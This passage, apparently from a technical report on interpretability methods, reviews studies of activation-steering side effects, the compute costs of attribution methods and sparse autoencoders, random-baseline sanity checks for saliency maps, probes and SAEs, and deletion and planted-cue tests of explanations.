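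The measured damage from steering depends as much on the benchmark as on the steering strength. At a strength of 3.0, the model still answers more than half of the MMLU questions correctly but can hardly do school mathematics. One likely reason is that a worked solution fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves 85% of eight-step problems, but if its accuracy per step drops to 85%, it solves only 27% of them. A multiple-choice test that needs only one letter per answer can miss this kind of damage.

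To compare two features, evaluators should match them on the intended effect, not on the clamp value. With a second refusal feature clamped at 2.5, the model also refused 76.5% of harmful prompts. It scored 62.0% on MMLU and 38.9% on GSM8K, compared with 63.4% and 76.6% for the first feature. The first feature is clearly the better choice, but comparing both at a clamp of 2.5 would have confused differences in feature quality with differences in steering strength.

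### How large are the losses in newer studies?

Later studies differ on how much steering reduces a model's general ability. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that chooses SAE features and their strengths from a plain-language request such as "be funny". On 171 MMLU questions, Auto Steer lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 46.3% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 85.5% to 73.4% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Putting the request in the prompt instead slightly raised accuracy in both. When Auto Steer made the smaller model "educational", accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors. The study tested only the strengths that Auto Steer chose, so weaker steering might have lowered accuracy less.

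In contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by less than 5%, although one score changed by more than 12 points. Differences in steering method and strength could explain much of the disagreement, and neither benchmark requires long written solutions.

Raj's study shows how much the success of steering depends on the loss a developer will accept. Raj tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, steering each behaviour up and down, which gave 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the steering strength with the largest intended effect that kept losses on three benchmarks within a set limit, then retested it on new questions. A strength passed if it still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit.

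| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed the retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Most failures at the 1-point limit came from the benchmarks, while the intended effect persisted in 23 of the 24 cases. But that limit is strict, because the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy must be no more than a point below zero. If steering changes 3% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the interval still falls below the limit.

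The settings chosen at the 3-point limit also caused harm that the three benchmarks did not measure. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, though with only 64 questions, most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. Perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia text, an increase in loss of about 0.06 nats. The intended effects also weakened when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. Steering could still increase or decrease flattery, but steering hallucination in either direction slightly increased it.

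### Side effects on other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured what happens to other safety-related behaviours when developers steer one of them. They summarise the changes across all the tests that were not the target:

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight. It also removes their sign, so an improvement counts as much as a decline of the same size. Evaluators therefore need the individual results as well.

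In tests of five steering methods on three small models, attempts to reduce hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Removing refusals worsened moral judgement by up to 26%. The largest deterioration, up to 76%, was in social behaviours such as flattering users or prolonging conversations. These side effects appeared even though the standard procedure discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average of more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence.

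*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested 67 behaviours in three models and found that the similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the side effects. The effects were often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour might strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. Similarity cannot explain this asymmetry because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered towards. A separate forecasting method predicted which behaviours would change and whether they would increase or decrease, which could help evaluators decide what to test first.

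*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No method that steers activations had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects, although some beat prompting on AxBench, an earlier benchmark that measures fewer side effects. Methods that learned the intervention by training usually did less damage than those that averaged activations.

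Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tasks, as it did for GSM8K in the Llama example. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, so small disturbances in general did not cause them. Steering usually still had its intended effect in languages other than English, but most methods harmed fluency and relevance more than in English.

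Steering only the tokens that seem to need it can reduce the damage, but this depends on identifying them correctly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that intervenes when an activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, steering towards compassion largely preserved general abilities, while steering towards honesty lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. Neutral tokens fell on the "dishonest" side of the boundary, so the method steered text that needed no correction.

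### Why exact Shapley values are expensive

Attribution methods do not alter the model, so their main cost is computing time. SHAP uses Shapley values, which give each of n input features its average contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum is over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 10 with no information, 20 with income alone, 14 with debts alone and 30 with both. Income adds 10 points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 13. Debts add 4 or 10, for a value of 7. The two values add up to the total change of 20.

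With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate. Twenty features give 1,048,576 sets, which would take almost three hours at a hundredth of a second each. Thirty features would take about four months at the same rate. The calculation takes even longer if the software fills in the unknown features with values from many other examples and averages the results. Faster exact algorithms exist for some models, including decision trees, but not for neural networks in general.

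Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample. One way is to average a feature's contribution over m random orders, which gives a standard error of σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the contributions. If σ is 0.2, a hundred orders give a standard error of 0.02. That is too large to tell which of two features matters more when their true values are 0.05 and 0.04, and a second run could easily reverse the ranking. If the two estimates are independent, making the difference twice its standard error would take about 3,200 orders. For 20 features, that means roughly 67,000 model evaluations, still far fewer than a million.

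### Integrated gradients

A basic saliency map needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, averages the gradients along a straight path from a neutral input x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Computers approximate the integral in steps, commonly 20 to 300, and each step needs its own forward and backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 50 steps take about as much as 150 ordinary predictions.

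Using too few steps gives wrong scores. For the function F(x) = x², with a path from 0 to 1, the correct attribution is 1. Taking the gradient at the end of each step gives 1.25 with four steps and 1.02 with fifty. Users can check for this error because the attributions should add up to F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the start of the path and x is the end. A large gap means users need more steps, but a small one does not prove the explanation is useful.

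### Training and storing sparse autoencoders

Training an SAE takes a lot of computing resources, and running one can too. O'Brien and colleagues trained small SAEs at six layers of Phi-3 Mini on about 2 billion tokens, which took around a week on one Nvidia A100 processor. Each activation contains 3,072 numbers, so saving one layer's activations at two bytes per number would take about 12 terabytes. Developers can instead rerun the model whenever they need the activations, but this takes more computing time.

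Each of these SAEs had 24,576 features and about 151 million weights. Calculating one SAE's feature strengths adds roughly 2% to the computation the model does for each token. An SAE with a million features would have 6.1 billion weights, more than the 3.8 billion in Phi-3 Mini, and would add about 80% to the computation. A full suite would include SAEs for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output in all 32 layers. At a million features each, those 96 SAEs would take up about 1.2 terabytes.

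### Labelling features automatically

Someone also has to work out what the features mean, and with millions of them developers leave this to language models. The cheapest approach shows a model the texts that most activate a feature and asks for a description. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that also writes test prompts, checks whether they activate the feature and revises the description. They measured the cost of both approaches on 26 features, using GPT-4o mini:

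| | One-shot label | Repeated testing and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the language model | 1 | 13 |
| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 |
| Time | 7.4 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Cost per feature | $0.0002 | $0.0061 |

The more careful method costs 34 times as much, but a million features would still cost only about $6,100. Processing them one at a time would take more than five years, so developers would have to run many in parallel. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project that using the more capable GPT-5.4 would cost about $0.12 per feature, or $124,000 per million. The actual cost may be higher, since the same projection gives $0.002 per feature for GPT-4o mini, a third of what they measured.

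The benefit of the extra spending is less clear. In tests, one of the revised descriptions beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini and 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. These win rates do not show that revision improves the typical description, though the tests may still help identify features with no single meaning.

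### Running probes on deployed models

Probes need by far the least computation of these methods to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs about 8,000 operations per token, while the model needs about 16 billion. A thousand such probes would add only 0.05% to the computation. Developers also have to collect labelled examples, train the probes and retrain them when the model changes, which may well take more resources than running them.

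A developer who also wants a second language model of similar size as a monitor can run a probe on every conversation and send the second model only those the probe flags. If the probe flagged 2% of conversations, and these were of average length, the second model would add about 2% to the running cost instead of 100%. It could correct the probe's false alarms, but it couldn't catch harmful conversations the probe missed because it would never receive them.

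## Does the explanation depend on the trained model? Tests with random baselines

Testing whether explanations are true is hard, so evaluators often start with null baselines, in which the learned part is random. If an explanation scores just as well on such a baseline, the score is no evidence about what the model learned.

### The logic of a random baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If an analyst tests 1,000 unrelated places at the 5% significance level, about 50 will look significant by chance.

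*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this mistake with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests removes such weak correlations. It does not help when a result is far above chance but no better than a random network would give. In that case the evaluator has to compare the result with the random network's:

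1. Choose what to randomise. Random weights test whether training matters, and shuffled labels test whether the link between inputs and answers matters. Resetting a single block of layers tests whether the finding depends on that block.
2. Rerun the whole pipeline on the random version, including any training, tuning and selection of the best features. If researchers pick the best of 70,000 features from the real model and an arbitrary one from the random model, the selection alone will produce a gap.
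3. Score both versions with the same metric.
4. Repeat the random version with different seeds and report the spread.

If r of the B random versions score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 0.25 with three random versions and 1/21, or 0.048, with 20, so a test at the usual 5% level does not need hundreds of runs. Some baselines also take little compute, such as rotating the activations at one layer in a random direction, which requires no retraining.

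### Saliency maps that survive randomisation

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of test to image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels. If the saliency map for a CT scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

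Basic saliency maps, which use plain gradients, and GradCAM maps, which are coarser and computed from the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper maps by discarding negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without using a model. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the maps did change, but they still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, so a person might have found them convincing.

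Integrated gradients passes the test only if its users look at the signs of its scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. After several blocks of layers had become random, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the signs were scrambled. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, but stayed well above zero when they ignored them.

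### Was the saliency test fair?

Later researchers accepted that an explanation should depend on the model but disputed what the test had shown. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network should attend to it and a random network may respond to it too. A good method would then produce similar maps for both networks.

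Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, they joined two photographs of objects from different groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one. The method therefore does respond to the model, at least on this task. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is example maps judged by eye. Adebayo and colleagues warned against this kind of judgement, although here the designers knew which half of the picture mattered.

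Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in the similarity measure. Structural similarity, one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used, compares two maps A and B patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patch, σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that outputs pure noise thus gets an almost perfect score for responding to the model. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps the basic saliency map to pass.

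Resetting the top layers also leaves the lower ones unchanged, and if those do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues proved that, for a single neuron with random weights, if one group of inputs is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, resetting that layer may hardly alter the output, in which case a faithful map should hardly change either.

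How researchers randomise the weights also matters, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). In its image tests, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. One possible explanation it gives is that random weights make the network's function less smooth and the gradients noisier, which would make these methods look sensitive for the reason Binder and colleagues describe.

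Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only as pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass. Guided backpropagation failed the original test but did better than integrated gradients when the researchers checked whether blurring the highlighted regions changed the prediction. A developer choosing a saliency method should run the randomisation test on images from the intended task, preferably with several objects in each, and should not treat a lower similarity as a better result.

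### Control tasks for probes

A successful probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this risk by comparing a real task with a control task. The real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising each word's label.

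selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large neural network probe can also learn almost any labels it is given. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most common way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

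Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer helps a probe memorise because it makes words easier to identify.

Accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, so low selectivity does not always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which replaces the usual probe with a prompt to the model, reports 74.5% accuracy on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real one. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love"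 can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe simply memorises each word's label.

Researchers have since adapted control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they must have used information beyond position. The average margin in AUC was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

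The size of the gap between real and control scores matters as much as the choice of control. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) used a language model's word vectors to predict human descriptions of concepts, such as what a thing looks like or what category it belongs to. Real descriptions scored clearly higher than shuffled ones, although they call the scores nearly equal. On one dataset, the real descriptions scored 0.25, shuffled ones 0.10 and random numbers 0.01, and on another, the real and shuffled scores were 0.74 and 0.30. Because the pattern of common and rare descriptions is predictable by itself, the real scores should be compared with the shuffled scores rather than with zero, but the shuffled scores are not evidence that the vectors lack meaning.

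More worryingly, replacing just the categories with random ones lowered the first score only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23. But the other descriptions stayed correct, so the overall score could not fall far even if the vectors did encode categories. Scoring the categories separately would have been a better test.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions had Pythia's weights from before training. For others, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. As another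 control, they ran the trained model on noise by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

To score interpretability, Heap and colleagues had a language model describe each feature. A language model then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a set of texts. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, and only the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random models. The gap in interpretability between trained and random models was wider in the smallest model. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which SAEs on trained models did clearly better, one on single-layer transformers and another on chess-playing models.

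A random network can yield readable features because it preserves much of its input. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few meaningful directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same few strengths, so an SAE can still find them. One feature in a random version of Pythia responded to the word "small", and another to "tasks". Descriptions of these features can be accurate, but they describe the input text rather than anything the model learned.

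Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two kinds of model. For each feature they calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t,

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models it stayed low. High entropy is not enough by itself, because features from the noise control had it too. But only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and they tested it only on Pythia.

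### How many true features do SAEs recover?

With real models, nobody knows which features an SAE should find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity level, then measured how closely its features matched the true directions.

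When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, SAEs of four types explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the types, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the strongest features across a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which arranges features in a hierarchy), recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones. Given the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for roughly 50 to 60% of all feature activations, which makes the high explained variance less surprising. An SAE like this could describe most of what is active in a typical input and still miss nearly every rare feature, including dangerous ones.

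TopK SAEs were an exception, recovering 43% of the features in this test. When all directions were equally common, they recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the TopK advantage is an artefact of the simplified data. But TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark whose features are correlated. On that benchmark, with 20 active features, the four SAE types ranked in the same order for explained variance and feature recovery, so reconstruction quality is sometimes informative.

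### Frozen baselines on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three versions in which part of the SAE was random. An SAE's decoder contains the features' directions, and its encoder determines when each feature is active.

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, while the thresholds and directions learn.
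- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

The evaluation used three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test had a language model describe each feature and then predict which texts would activate it. Sparse probing measured how well the single best feature predicted a property such as sentiment. Causal editing replaced feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to see whether the model would say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

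The baselines' headline scores are 0.87 for interpretability (compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE), 0.69 for sparse probing (compared with 0.72), and 0.73 for causal editing (compared with 0.72). The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the baseline editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features.

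| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

A useless SAE would score 0.50 on sparse probing, the same as guessing, so the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's gain over chance. Among 73,728 features, one will probably track sentiment fairly well even if its direction is random. The frozen decoder's score is good evidence that an SAE can get a high probing score even if training did not find the right directions.

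Causal editing also has a floor of about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. In tests on Llama 3 8B, a frozen SAE that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485. The frozen decoder in the table improved on 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did. In Llama and in a later layer of Gemma, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which leaves almost no room for a baseline to do worse.

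The interpretability test did clearly distinguish the trained SAE from one baseline, the frozen encoder. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Across models, layers and baselines, the trained SAEs were also significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The results support Korznikov and colleagues' criticism that good scores on these tests are not sufficient evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features, but they don't support the stronger claim that trained SAEs do no better than random ones.

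### Is the soft-frozen baseline random?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the baseline that learns most. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction of the form

v = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely, so a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any such direction. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best match to a given target would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1.

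Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within any feature's permitted range is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the features cannot match the true directions exactly, but they can still move a long way towards them. Varying the cap shows how much this movement matters. All the SAEs in the next table started from directions drawn uniformly at random. The fixed version therefore differs from the frozen decoder above, whose directions followed the overall spread of real activations.

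| Minimum similarity to the starting direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Allowing the directions to move slightly, to a similarity of 0.95, raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the causal editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. The soft-frozen baseline's success at causal editing therefore depends on what it learned. The sparse probing score did not improve, so the finding that random directions do nearly as well on that test does not depend on the soft-frozen baseline.

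Korznikov and colleagues chose this cap because, in one ordinary SAE, most directions were still close to where they had started after 5% of training, yet explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They infer that ordinary SAEs may also achieve much of their performance through small adjustments to random directions. If so, the soft-frozen version is a useful model of how SAEs learn, but it is not a null baseline in which nothing is learned.

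All three baselines also received activations from a trained Gemma model, whereas Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. A frozen SAE's good score may therefore reflect structure that Gemma learned, even if the SAE's own directions are arbitrary. Randomising the model helps test whether a feature reflects the model's training, while freezing parts of the SAE helps test whether training the SAE was worthwhile. For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

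## Does the explanation identify what the model uses? Deletion and ground-truth tests

A saliency map may highlight the wrong pixels even if it changes when evaluators randomize the network's weights. To test whether a model relies on the parts of the input that an explanation highlights, evaluators either remove those parts and measure the effect, or build a model for which they already know which parts matter.

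### Deleting the most important inputs

In a deletion test on images, evaluators rank the pixels by attribution, replace the top 10% with a plain colour and measure the network's accuracy. They then repeat this with larger shares. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. The test takes little compute and examines the same model that the explanation is about.

But the network never saw photographs full of holes during training, so it may fail because the image is unfamiliar. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to name the object was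 therefore still in the picture, and the first network failed mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
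4. Repeat with five random starts, with shares from 10% to 90%, and with control rankings that ignore the model, such as a random order or the output of an edge detector.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the ranking. On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation never beat the random order and usually did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, did not beat it either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random. Squaring the scores without averaging helped only slightly.

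The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose a network recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, and an explanation correctly highlights it. When the watermark is removed, the retrained network learns to recognise the horse itself and stays accurate, so the correct explanation scores badly.

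Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. However, their own artificial dataset shows that accuracy after retraining can hold steady even when the original model used the removed features. Only four of the dataset's 16 features carry information about the label. When they deleted the other 12 first, the original linear model soon got worse, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues count this in ROAR's favour, because ranking those 12 first was the worst possible ranking. But the formula for the data adds the same random noise, in different proportions, to all 16 features, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The original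 model got worse at least partly because it was using those 12 features.

### Why blurring a map improves its score

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some differences were small. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later variant.

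The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random positions left a retrained network with 71% accuracy. Removing one random rectangle of the same size left it with 28%, because neighbouring pixels could no longer fill the gaps. Using a blurred map to choose which pixels to remove takes out larger patches and so destroys more information. This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

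Song and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the data has two random binary features and the label equals the first. One set of explanations points to the feature the model supposedly uses, which is the first feature half the time and the second feature otherwise. Another set always points to the first feature, whatever the model does. This second set contains no information about the model, but it gets the better ROAR score because deleting the first feature always makes the label unpredictable.

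A developer choosing which features to collect may find ROAR useful, because it measures how well a retrained model can predict from the data that remains. Someone auditing a particular model needs the ordinary deletion test, with replacements that look as natural as possible. In both cases, a fair control would be a random mask of the same size and shape as the one being tested.

### Planting a known cue

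Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by training a model to rely on a cue they chose. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. The network learned to treat the tag as a sign of a young child. They also used stripes and blurred backgrounds as cues, and ran tests on knee X-rays and dog photographs.

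To confirm that the model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes. They called a model faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and normal if it assigned fewer than 10% for every cue and class. They then compared saliency maps using structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical maps. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where an ideal map highlights only the tag.

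| Method | Faulty model, tag present: match with the ideal map | No tag: match between faulty and normal models' maps | Normal model, tag present: match with the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

A good method should score high in the first column and low in the other two. All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model ignored it. Guided backpropagation scored best in the first column and worst in the last, which might be expected, since it behaves much like an edge detector in randomisation tests. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

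The middle column represents a user who does not know about the tag and has no images containing it. If the faulty model's maps look like a normal model's, nothing will alert this user. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail in this situation. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. The maps did differ, but a user with only the faulty model has no normal maps to compare them with, and nothing in the images would suggest a tag.

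A study tested this more directly by asking 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3, the midpoint of the scale, with any of three kinds of explanation. Only one group gave a median of 2. Its members knew about the possible cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects the output.

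*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the more optimistic view that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. Other tests with planted cues give mixed results. Adebayo and colleagues cite a benchmark of artificial reasoning tasks by Kim and colleagues, in which attribution methods often highlighted irrelevant features even in simple settings. They also cite work on text by Bastings and colleagues, in which a method's success depended on the task, the cue and the dataset. Developers should therefore test methods on data similar to their own, planting the kinds of cues they are worried about.

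Evaluators can plant the answer in a language model's prompt, as they do in hint tests of a model's written reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework, first released in 2025, for testing whether highlighted words show which part of the supplied context a model used. The evaluators design the test so that they know in advance which part that is. For instance, if a passage falsely places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the model answers "Rome", the answer almost certainly came from the passage, and a correct explanation should highlight the sentence containing the false claim.

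### An impossibility theorem for attributions

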